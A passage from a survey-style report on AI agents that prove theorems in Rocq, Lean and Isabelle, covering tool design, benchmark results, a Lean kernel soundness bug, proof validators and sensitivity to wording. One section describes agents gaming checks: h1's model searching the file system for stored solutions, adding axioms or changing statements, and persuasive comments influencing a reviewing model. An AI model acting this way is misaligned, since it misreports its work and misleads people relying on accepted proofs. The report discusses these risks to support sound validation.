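In the Putnam run, the agent mostly wrote a whole file, compiled it and repaired the errors. It called the main compilation tool about 3,100 times, and roughly half of its compilations failed. It called the tool for running single tactics about 450 times, almost always on the three hardest problems. It used this tool to see the goals where a proof was stuck. Baudart and colleagues conclude that compiling whole files was enough for these problems and that stepping through tactics helped only with debugging.

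*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that relying on compilation alone is slow. The researchers started with a tool that could only compile files and had Claude Fable 5 propose one change at a time. They generally kept the changes that helped smaller models prove more theorems. The resulting tools keep a Rocq session open, so the agent can run a tactic, undo it and see the new goals. A call takes about one millisecond, compared with 266 milliseconds for a full compilation.

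The table shows the share of the 244 miniF2F test problems that each model proved in Rocq, with five minutes per attempt. The middle column shows the results with rocq-mcp, the set of tools from the Putnam run.

| Model | Compiler only | rocq-mcp | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

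The five-minute limit probably explains much of the gap. Before the Putnam run, the older Opus 4.6 had proved 81% of the same problems with only the compiler, almost twice Opus 4.8's score here. On problems that models solved with all three sets of tools, they wrote about four times as many tokens with only the compiler as with the new tools. Running single tactics therefore seems to save time and money more than it makes new proofs possible, at least for competition problems.

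The new tools also helped on five small projects in which the agent had to write several files of definitions and proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 20 attempts with the tools and 10 with the compiler alone, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 10 with the tools and 8 without them. Viennot and colleagues saw scores vary by about two between identical runs, so Terra's gain may be due to chance.

The models used a search tool for library lemmas heavily, but it didn't raise their success rate. Similarly, removing Loogle made little difference on AutoformBench. A tool that tries a list of standard automatic tactics did help, and it could prove 52 of the 244 problems without a model.

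The benefit did not fully carry over to Lean. Sonnet 5 solved 33% of 60 PutnamBench problems with a Lean version of the new tools, the same as with the compiler alone. It solved 42% with lean-lsp-mcp, a popular set of Lean tools. Viennot and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's training may have included lean-lsp-mcp. If so, the best tools for a model depend partly on which ones it was trained with.

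### Theorems about programs

A theorem about software often states that if one condition holds before some code runs, another holds afterwards. For example, if x is 3 before the instruction `x = x + 1`, it is 4 afterwards. Verification tools turn such claims into lemmas for a prover. These lemmas are often mathematically simple but long, because they list everything known about the program at that point.

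Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, describe a lemma from a small C program. Leaving aside conditions about machine arithmetic, the lemma is that if a whole number i lies between −9 and 10 and i² is at least 100, then i = 10. Their agent, AutoRocq, proved it in under three minutes, while a verification expert took 20. The agent tried 59 tactics, of which Rocq rejected 48.

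At each step, the model in AutoRocq either proposes one tactic or queries Rocq. For this lemma it sent the query `Search (_ * _ <= _ * _)`, which searches for known facts that compare two products. One result was the fact it needed, which relates the order of numbers to the order of their squares. If the same error keeps coming back, AutoRocq makes the model send a query before trying another tactic.

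The model also receives the proof as a tree, which shows how each open goal arose and which branches already have proofs. AutoRocq proved 31 of 70 sampled program lemmas. It proved 21 without queries and 28 without the tree, so the queries helped much more than the tree.

Lemmas about programs were harder to prove than more mathematical ones. AutoRocq, which uses the old general-purpose model GPT-4.1, proved 824 of 1,717 lemmas (48.0%) from existing Rocq projects but only 198 of 641 (30.9%) from C programs. Many of the 641 concern loop invariants, which are conditions that should hold on every pass through a loop. A language model proposed these invariants, and Tu and colleagues tested them but did not prove them, so some of the lemmas may be false.

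### Planning, reflection and debate

Choosing which lemmas to show the model is difficult in a large project. Many systems pick lemmas that share symbols with the goal, but the lemma a proof needs may look different from the goal. Sun and colleagues describe a goal about m, 2ˢ and the product 2ˢ · (m / 2ˢ). A search by shared symbols returns facts about powers of two, but the proof needs a rule for reordering a multiplication.

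Their agent, ReCent-Prover, therefore plans before it searches. The model first writes a proof plan in ordinary language, with steps such as "rearrange the multiplication". A model has already written descriptions of the available lemmas, and the agent compares each step with these descriptions. It finds similar existing proofs in the same way.

ReCent-Prover also reviews some tactics after Rocq has accepted them. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the theorem is about a list of data stored from a given position in memory. The model fixes the position and then starts an induction on the list. Rocq reports no error, but the induction hypothesis now covers only the original position, and the next step requires it for a later one. The model identifies the problem when it reviews the tactic, then undoes the tactic and records the reason for the next attempt. To limit computation, the agent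 reviews only tactics that can create several goals or make a goal unprovable, such as `induction` and `apply`.

Sun and colleagues tested their system on 200 CoqStoq theorems with OpenAI's o4-mini. With neither reflection nor planning before retrieval, it proved 118. Adding only planning raised this to 128, adding only reflection raised it to 130, and adding both raised it to 138. However, the full system used more than twice as many tokens per theorem as the simplest version, and they did not test the simplest version with the same number of tokens.

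Kozyrev and colleagues put more effort into planning. In their system, RocqStar, one model defends a plan and another criticises it for two rounds, then a judge writes the final version. RocqStar makes four plans this way and tries the two that score highest. If several attempts at a proof fail, a critic reviews the proof, and another model revises the plan.

RocqStar proved 33 of 50 theorems. It proved 28 when its plan came from a single call instead of a debate, 29 with no plan, and 24 without the critic. A plan made without a debate may therefore be no better than no plan, although a difference of five theorems is weak evidence.

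### More informative errors

*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a refinement loop like h1's, in which the model can also search the project's files. Its main addition is more detailed error feedback from Rocq. From the command line, Rocq reports where a proof failed but not the goal at that point, and it stops at the first error. RAIN runs the file again with a query just before the failed step to get the goal and assumptions. It then temporarily skips the failed branch so that Rocq can check the later ones, and collects up to two more errors for the model to fix in the same revision.

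The table compares the four agents with earlier methods. COPRA proposes tactics and reads the errors, Cobblestone keeps the working parts of failed proofs, and PALM repairs whole proofs with fixed rules and CoqHammer.

| Agent | Test set | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 641 lemmas from C programs | COPRA: about 179 | 198 |
| ReCent-Prover | 222 theorems from Rocq projects | Cobblestone: 93 | 114 |
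| RocqStar | 300 theorems about computer memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 attempts: 51% | 60% |
| RAIN | 93 CoqStoq theorems | PALM, 40 attempts: 61 | 84 in one attempt |

The rows use different theorems and models, so they can't be used to rank the four agents. But AutoRocq, ReCent-Prover and RAIN each used the same model as the baseline in their row, so their gains probably came from their design. RocqStar used a stronger critic and cost about $1.30 per theorem, compared with $0.25 for the 12 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

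Few of these studies include an ordinary coding agent, which is a harder test. Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ten times on each of 100 CoqStoq theorems. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, RAIN succeeded in 89.8% of attempts and Claude Code in 85.7%. With GPT-5.4, Codex succeeded in 94.7% and RAIN in 92.7%. On theorems that both RAIN and the other agent could solve, RAIN was cheaper. It cost 1.4 cents per attempt when compared with Claude Code, about half as much, and it cost 17% less than Codex. A coding agent with a good model and the Rocq compiler is therefore already a strong prover for existing projects, and special feedback mainly makes it cheaper.

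Memorised proofs don't seem to explain these results. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared a month after the release of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The high averages depend on short proofs. In the CoqStoq sample, 89 of the 100 human proofs have at most 30 steps, and RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts at those theorems, compared with 51.8% for the 11 theorems with longer proofs. The five theorems that RAIN never proved in ten attempts all come from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which uses a compact style of Rocq that the model seems to handle less well.

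### Tactic search on an operating-system kernel

The strongest recent result for tactic search comes from Isabelle. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and more than 100,000 lines of proof. Many of the proofs use the project's own tactic, `wp`, which works backwards from the condition that should hold after some code runs. He and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove a theorem about the kernel that a person can prove in three steps. Both models identified the project, but they misused `wp` or invented lemmas, and several rounds of Isabelle's error messages didn't help.

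He and colleagues instead trained small models on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the next step, taken from existing seL4 proofs. Each model guides a best-first search that corrects for length, as BFS-Prover does, and proposes 128 steps for each state. Several Isabelle tools and simple rules support the search:

- **Repair.** If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the program substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If the tactic doesn't work, it tries the same lemmas with 12 common tactics.
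- **Filtering.** Nitpick and QuickCheck look for counterexamples, and the program discards any state that has one. It also removes duplicate states.
- **Automation.** If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof from the 16 most promising states.

Filtering can remove most of a search tree. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had a counterexample, so about a quarter remained. This saves computing time, but He and colleagues found that detecting counterexamples did not directly raise the overall success rate. Repair helped most on 77 theorems for which the model had proposed no valid first step, and led to proofs of about a quarter of them.

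With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. An earlier model of similar size, trained to write whole seL4 proofs, proved 7.8%. The new system proved about 70% of theorems from parts of seL4 not in the training data.

Training accounted for much of this. Using tree search without Sledgehammer, the same small model proved almost nothing before training and about 60% of theorems afterwards. On a sample of 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek V3.2 proved 52% with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer, while the trained system proved 70%. Small models also suit this search because it needs many proposals, and running it with a general-purpose model cost about $4.10 per theorem.

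Tactic search is therefore still useful in a large project with many short proofs, a particular style and enough old proofs to train on. But He and colleagues didn't test a coding agent that could read the seL4 files, and they suggest that such agents might complement or replace parts of their system. In failed searches, 61% of the errors came from using lemmas, tactics or constants that didn't exist. The trained model gets only the proof state as input and relies on its training for names, while an agent like RAIN can look them up.

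The system's other weakness is long proofs. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and most failed searches had gone more than 30 steps deep before the budget ran out. Several of He's co-authors also worked on RAIN and cite this drop as a reason for having it revise whole proofs.

### Adding automation to an agent

Agents and classical automation tend to fail on different goals. As in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a model can break up the argument and leave the small steps to automation. In one seL4 proof, the search split a claim into cases by the type of an object, and Sledgehammer then proved the remaining goals one at a time.

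The systems call automation at different points. ReCent-Prover tries CoqHammer on every goal before it asks the model. Because Sledgehammer is slow, He and colleagues call it only after the search has failed. Tu and colleagues measured the benefit of automation on 60 lemmas about Linux kernel code, such as functions that copy memory or strings. AutoRocq proved 12 on its own and 18 when it could also call CoqHammer after the first failed tactic at each state. PALM proved 10, all with heavy use of CoqHammer.

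### Software verification in Lean

Newer agents have nearly solved some established software benchmarks in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyProver, an agent in which Claude Fable 5 can start subagents and test many tactics at once. It proved or disproved 597 of 600 lemmas from NTP4VC, an industrial benchmark, and all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verified programs.

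They then created harder tasks by having a model solve programming puzzles in Rust, translating the programs into Lean and generating statements about them. Proofs of these statements have to deal with details that a mathematical description would leave out, such as a sum too large for a 32-bit integer or a read past the end of a list. To show that a program always returns an answer, the agent has to prove that none of these failures can happen.

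With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000. Ganguly and colleagues asked for some false statements, such as claims with a missing assumption or a bound that is off by one, so the proportion proved is not a plain success rate.

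## What does an accepted proof guarantee?

When Lean accepts a proof, the result can still be wrong in three ways. The kernel may have a bug that makes it accept a false statement. The file may prove a different theorem from the one the agent received, or rely on an extra axiom. Or the formal statement may not express what its author meant. Programs can guard against the first two problems, but the third usually takes a person who knows the mathematics.

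### Can the kernel accept a false theorem?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, which had been open for almost a century. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file, made with help from AI, contained no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

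In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For some of these types, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. This version omitted parameters that the definition never used, so the kernel didn't check them. An ill-formed expression in one of those positions could lead to a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

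An honest proof would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, because Lean's front end, which translates a user's file for the kernel, does check those parameters. Only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel could reach the bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter proof of `False` that used the same bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

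De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in Lean's logic. Separate evidence indicates that the logic is sound. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites Werner's 1997 result showing how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large sets.

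Because Lean produces a proof term, users can have a second kernel check it. The main independent kernel is Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, a different language from the official kernel's. Kumar's file exploited a bug in the official kernel that Nanoda did not have, but a week-old copy of Nanoda accepted the file because it also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy had neither. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug.

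Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, draws a different lesson from this in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a prover's kernel. He thinks proof terms use a lot of memory for little benefit. Isabelle doesn't need them, because its programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

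Two days later, de Moura reported cases of the kind Paulson had not seen. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for more mistakes, and Nanoda caught every one the AI found. None of these mistakes came from an attempt to prove a theorem, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

A second kernel helps more when it is more independent of the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. A second kernel also protects better against accidents than against a deliberate attack. Two unrelated programs are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but an attacker who knows a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both, as Kumar's file did.

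Lean has come with four additional kernels since version 4.35.0, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked this proof, which makes the argument partly circular, but the check could be wrong only if the proof triggered a bug in the official kernel. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

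A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm, since the two languages' compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. The remaining difficulty is project size. De Moura says that the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to projects as large as Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has over 13 million lines, or another Lean project, which has over 50 million.

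*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used the verified kernel in November to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner writes that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean for years, and that the sudden increase in the summer of 2026 came from AI models that are good at finding them. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to.

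### Does the file prove the stated theorem?

An agent has easier ways to cheat than finding a kernel bug. Training that rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its file also rewards files that exploit a gap in the checks. An agent can look for shortcuts even without such training, as h1's model did when it searched the file system for stored solutions. Whoever designs the program that decides whether a proof counts therefore has to assume that the agent may have cheated.

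The simplest check is to list the axioms behind a theorem, which are the facts it assumes without proof. Lean has a command for this:

```lean
#print axioms and_swap
```

Lean lists no axioms that `and_swap`, the four-line proof at the start of this report, depends on. If the last line were `sorry`, the list would include `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. An axiom that an agent adds would also appear in the list. The kernel accepts new axioms because an axiom by definition needs no proof, so a separate program has to reject them.

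Most Mathlib proofs use some of three standard axioms, and Moalla and colleagues accept only proofs that depend on no others:

- `propext` states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` is for constructions that treat related objects as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4, and makes those objects equal.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection known to have one.

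This rule also excludes the tactic `native_decide`, which proves a statement by running a compiled program. The model may use it to explore, but SafeVerify rejects a final proof that depends on it, because users would have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

The axiom list shows what a proof assumes but not whether it proves the right theorem. SafeVerify therefore compares the finished theorem with the original statement and has the kernel check the proof again. The definitions must also stay the same, because changing one changes the meaning of a theorem that uses it, even if the theorem's text is identical.

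Comparator, a validator from the Lean project, takes a challenge file containing the statement and a solution file containing the proof. A short third file lists the names of the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, and can turn on an additional check with Nanoda. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses Comparator to verify every solution automatically.

A validator also needs to check an untrusted file in a separate process from the one that compiled it, because Lean files can run code while they compile. This separation protects against some kernel bugs too. The Lean (2026) release note of 22 July describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It did not affect Comparator, because the malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel. The bug behind the Collatz file did affect Comparator, and the Lean (2026) release note for its fix recommends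 updating Nanoda along with Lean.

In AlphaProof Nexus, Tsoukalas and colleagues limit what the model can change by putting markers in the Lean file around the parts it may edit. The theorem is outside these markers. Each file compiles in an isolated sandbox. If the final validation fails, the basic agent returns to its previous sketch.

h1 lets the model submit a disproof if the statement appears false, preferably by proving the negation of the entire original statement, with all its assumptions. Otherwise, the model could drop an assumption and refute a stronger claim than the original. The prompt also includes an instruction to attempt a disproof only with a counterexample or a rigorous argument, not because the theorem seems hard.

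A reviewing model like AxProverBase's is useful alongside a validator because it can detect a suspicious change that no fixed rule covers. It is a poor substitute for a validator because it can be wrong, and a persuasive comment in the file may influence its output.

### Does the statement mean what its author intended?

No kernel or validator can check whether a theorem states what a mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to state that every whole number other than 1 has a prime factor. The first theorem below states this correctly, and each of the others leaves out one condition.

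```lean
theorem intended (n : ℕ) (h : n ≠ 1) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n := by sorry

theorem missing_assumption (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n := by sorry

theorem missing_prime (n : ℕ) (h : n ≠ 1) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p ∣ n := by sorry
```

The sign ∃ means "there is", and `p ∣ n` means that p divides n. All three statements compile. The second is false, because 1 has no prime factor. The third is true but trivial, because 1 divides every number.

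The trivial version is the more dangerous mistake because an agent will prove it in one line, and the proof will pass every check in the last two sections. An agent can't prove the false version, and a good one may expose the mistake by refuting it with n = 1. The flawed Rocq statement of the 2025 Putnam problem A3 was also trivial to prove.

h1 found several false statements in Formal Conjectures by proving short disproofs of them. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about which shapes are equivalent to a sphere, and it lacked a hypothesis. When an agent refutes a conjecture that topologists studied for a century in a few lines, the likeliest explanation is an error in the statement. The maintainers have since corrected most of the statements that Moalla and colleagues list.

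Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus solved, asks whether a certain set has positive density. Density can mean at least three things. Natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that are in the set. That share may not approach a single number, so mathematicians also use lower and upper density, which are roughly the lowest and highest values it keeps returning to.

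For example, the numbers with an even number of digits (10 to 99, 1000 to 9999 and so on) make up about 91% of the numbers up to 99, 9% of those up to 999, and 91% of those up to 9999. This set has a lower density of about 9% and an upper density of about 91%, but no natural density. It would be misleading to say that the set lacks positive density merely because its share never settles.

AlphaProof Nexus first proved versions of problem 125 and part of problem 741 that were stated in terms of natural density. The wording then changed to "lower density" for problem 125 and "upper density" for problem 741, and the system solved both again. The first proofs were correct, but the change showed that they were proofs of different statements.

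In another case, only the person who posed the problem could settle what it meant. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved a formal version that used real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved it correct.

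Tests can catch some mistakes in formal definitions before an agent attempts a conjecture. Gemini had translated the conjectures from the integer-sequence encyclopedia into Lean, and Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to prove the first few terms of each sequence from its formal definition before attempting the conjecture. Suppose a sequence counts the primes up to and including n, so that it begins 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 from n = 0. If the Lean definition counted only the primes below n, it would begin 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, and the agent would be unable to prove that the third term is 1.

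Such test lemmas can miss a wrong definition that agrees with the right one for the first few terms, and a correct definition doesn't ensure that the conjecture using it is stated correctly. People therefore still have to review the statements, as experts on the AlphaProof Nexus team did after each Erdős problem the system solved.

### Four tests for AI-written Lean

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, sets out how to judge a claim that Lean has checked a theorem in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post proposes four questions:

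1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

The post illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who knows both Lean and the theorem can spot the error quickly.

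Other statements take far longer to check because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

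Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. The proof is weaker evidence that the definitions don't let in too much, since an overly broad definition could make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

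Compiling the code can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

The post applies these questions to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's models worked on each result for three hours on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but Lean had not necessarily checked their main results. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

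One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, and Buzzard calls this result impressive but not the full conjecture. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other Lean proofs to fail the four tests, but as of November nobody had run the tests on all of them.

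A small website that had published 26 Lean files ran the tests on its own work. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them. This is a tiny sample, but it shows how a sound proof can accompany an exaggerated claim.

Mathematicians can check a formal statement in their own field without becoming Lean experts. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that language models had formalised his papers correctly. He knew exactly what the theorems were supposed to say, so a reader of someone else's paper may need longer. In some of his projects, a person guides the definitions and statements, which Lean can't check against their intended meaning, and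 the model writes the rest.

Some mathematicians want more than a correct statement and an accepted proof. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as essentially an appeal to authority. Friedman would not claim to know that one of OpenAI's theorems is true without studying the proof and finding it convincing.

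## How much does success depend on wording, library version and chance?

A proof that Lean accepts counts as a success no matter how the agent found it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the same agent might have proved the theorem if someone had stated it differently, used another version of Mathlib or run the agent again.

### Equivalent statements

Lean accepts the proof of `n_plus_one` below and rejects the proof of `one_plus_n`.

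```lean
theorem n_plus_one (m n : ℕ) (h : n + 1 = m) : m = n + 1 := h.symm

theorem one_plus_n (m n : ℕ) (h : n + 1 = m) : m = 1 + n := h.symm
```

`h.symm` swaps the sides of the assumption h, so it proves m = n + 1. Lean defines n + 1 as the number after n, but it can't simplify 1 + n in the same way while n is unknown. A proof of `one_plus_n` therefore also needs the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses n + 1 and 1 + n to show why a proof of one statement may not fit an equivalent one. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves both theorems, so the difference matters less for a prover that automates such steps.

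To measure the effect of wording, Olejniczak and colleagues built a set of about 5,700 statements from the 488 miniF2F problems. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem. In one, it replaced the condition x² + 4x + 4 < 20 with (x + 2)² < 20. The researchers removed rewrites that made a problem trivial or pointlessly complicated. For the rest, they required Lean proofs that the original and the rewrite imply each other.

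They then tested three trained provers that write a whole proof in one pass, with no feedback from Lean. The table shows the share of test problems that each proved with 64 total attempts per problem. In the last column, the prover makes eight attempts at each of eight rewrites.

| Prover | Original wording | One random rewrite | Eight random rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
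| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.8% |

A random rewrite of a problem lowered each prover's success rate by two to three percentage points on average, but the effect on a single problem could be far larger. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some problems as originally stated, but proved rewritten versions in 8 of 16 attempts, or even all 16.

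Models probably do better on the original wording partly because it is familiar. Half of miniF2F is a validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model during training. With eight attempts per problem, a random rewrite lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score by 7.3 points on the validation problems and only 2.0 on the test problems.

Splitting attempts across several wordings reduces the risk of using them all on a bad one. Suppose a prover succeeds in 20% of its attempts at one wording and never succeeds with another. Eight attempts at one of the two, chosen at random, have a 42% chance of producing a proof, while four attempts at each have a 59% chance. But eight attempts at the better wording have an 83% chance, so splitting them is worse if the original is reliably the better wording. This fits the table, where eight rewrites always beat one random rewrite but beat the original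 for only two of the three provers.

A user with a new theorem has no ready-made rewrites, so Olejniczak and colleagues also generate them automatically by applying equalities and equivalences from Mathlib to the statement. They keep the seven versions whose text the prover predicts best, and divide the attempts among these and the original. On a set of altered inequality problems, this raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate from 37.3% to 45.5% with 64 attempts. On the unaltered problems, the rate fell from 66.7% to 64.7%.

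Provers that reason at length before writing a proof usually had a smaller drop in success rate after a rewrite. The success rate of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B fell from 58.9% to 56.0% with one attempt per problem, and from 77.5% to 76.7% with 32.

### Rewrites by mathematicians

GPT-5.4's rewrites mostly change the algebra or the notation. For *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), experts made deeper changes to 30 undergraduate and graduate problems, so that each looked quite different but relied on the same mathematics. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) form the triangle given by x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. The rewritten problem is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points.

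Yuan and colleagues tested 14 systems on both versions. The table leaves out the problems where a system solved both versions or neither.

| System | Solved only the original | Solved only the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised version | 2 | 2 |
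| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base version | 0 | 0 |
| Six other systems, each | 4 | 2 |

Eleven systems did better on the originals, three did equally well on both versions, and none did better on the rewrites. A system can also solve only one version by luck, but this should happen as often with the rewrite as with the original. If a system solved only one version of each of six problems, and chance decided which, a 6–0 split in either direction would happen about 3% of the time and a split of 4–2 or wider about two-thirds of the time. Most rows are therefore weak evidence on their own. Combining them adds less evidence than it might seem to, because all the systems worked on the same 30 problems and several share an underlying model.

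Some of the rewrites may be harder to prove. In the triangle example, the proof also needs the fact that the smallest convex set containing some points consists of their weighted averages. A prover may fail here because it is missing a library lemma as well as because the wording is unfamiliar.

The rest of the prompt also affects success. Yuan and colleagues gave four models a hint in English about which theorem or method to use. The hints helped two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially lowered the scores of Goedel-Prover-SFT and Goedel-Prover-DPO. The two Goedel models were trained specially to write Lean, and the hints may have made the prompt less like their training data.

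### Wording and agents

Most of these results concern provers that get no feedback, or very little. Yuan and colleagues also ran two agents, Codex and OpenGauss, on their main benchmark, but didn't include them in the comparison of rewrites. An agent should be able to recover from a small change such as 1 + n with one more round of revision, because Lean's error shows both the expected statement and the one that `h.symm` proves.

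Deeper rewrites could still be a problem for agents. Goedel-Prover-V2 had the widest gap in the table even with two rounds of correction after its first 32 proofs. It got far less feedback than h1 or AxProverBase gets, though, so how much a full agent would lose is unknown.

Running Lean also matters because models are bad at predicting what it will accept. Yuan and colleagues showed four general-purpose models valid Lean theorems that look like nonsense, such as one that relies on the first element of an empty list being 0, the default value Lean assigns in that case. Asked whether the code would compile, GPT-5.5 was right 58% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro could nearly always explain the trick. All of the examples compile, so this test shows that the models reject strange code too readily, but not how well they judge ordinary proofs.

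Wording also affects systems that start from an informal proof. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had seven models translate informal proofs, and four paraphrases of each, into Lean. The correctness of the translations varied with the style of the paraphrase, though some of this variation is probably chance, because each model produced only one translation per version in the main test. When the researchers altered a number in a proof, for example by changing 2x = 14 to 2x = 16, the models often put the original number back when they should have kept the change. That may help to prove the theorem, but it would hide an error from someone using Lean to check the informal proof.

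### Outdated imports

A Lean file begins by importing the library files it needs. Mathlib's maintainers regularly rename results and move files, so code that compiled a year ago may fail today. Models have learned Lean from code written for many versions.

In AxProverBase, Requena and colleagues found that bad imports made up 56% of the errors from Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those from Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Gemini models tended to use imports that were incomplete, invented or from older versions of Mathlib, even though the prompt specified the versions and the models could search the library.

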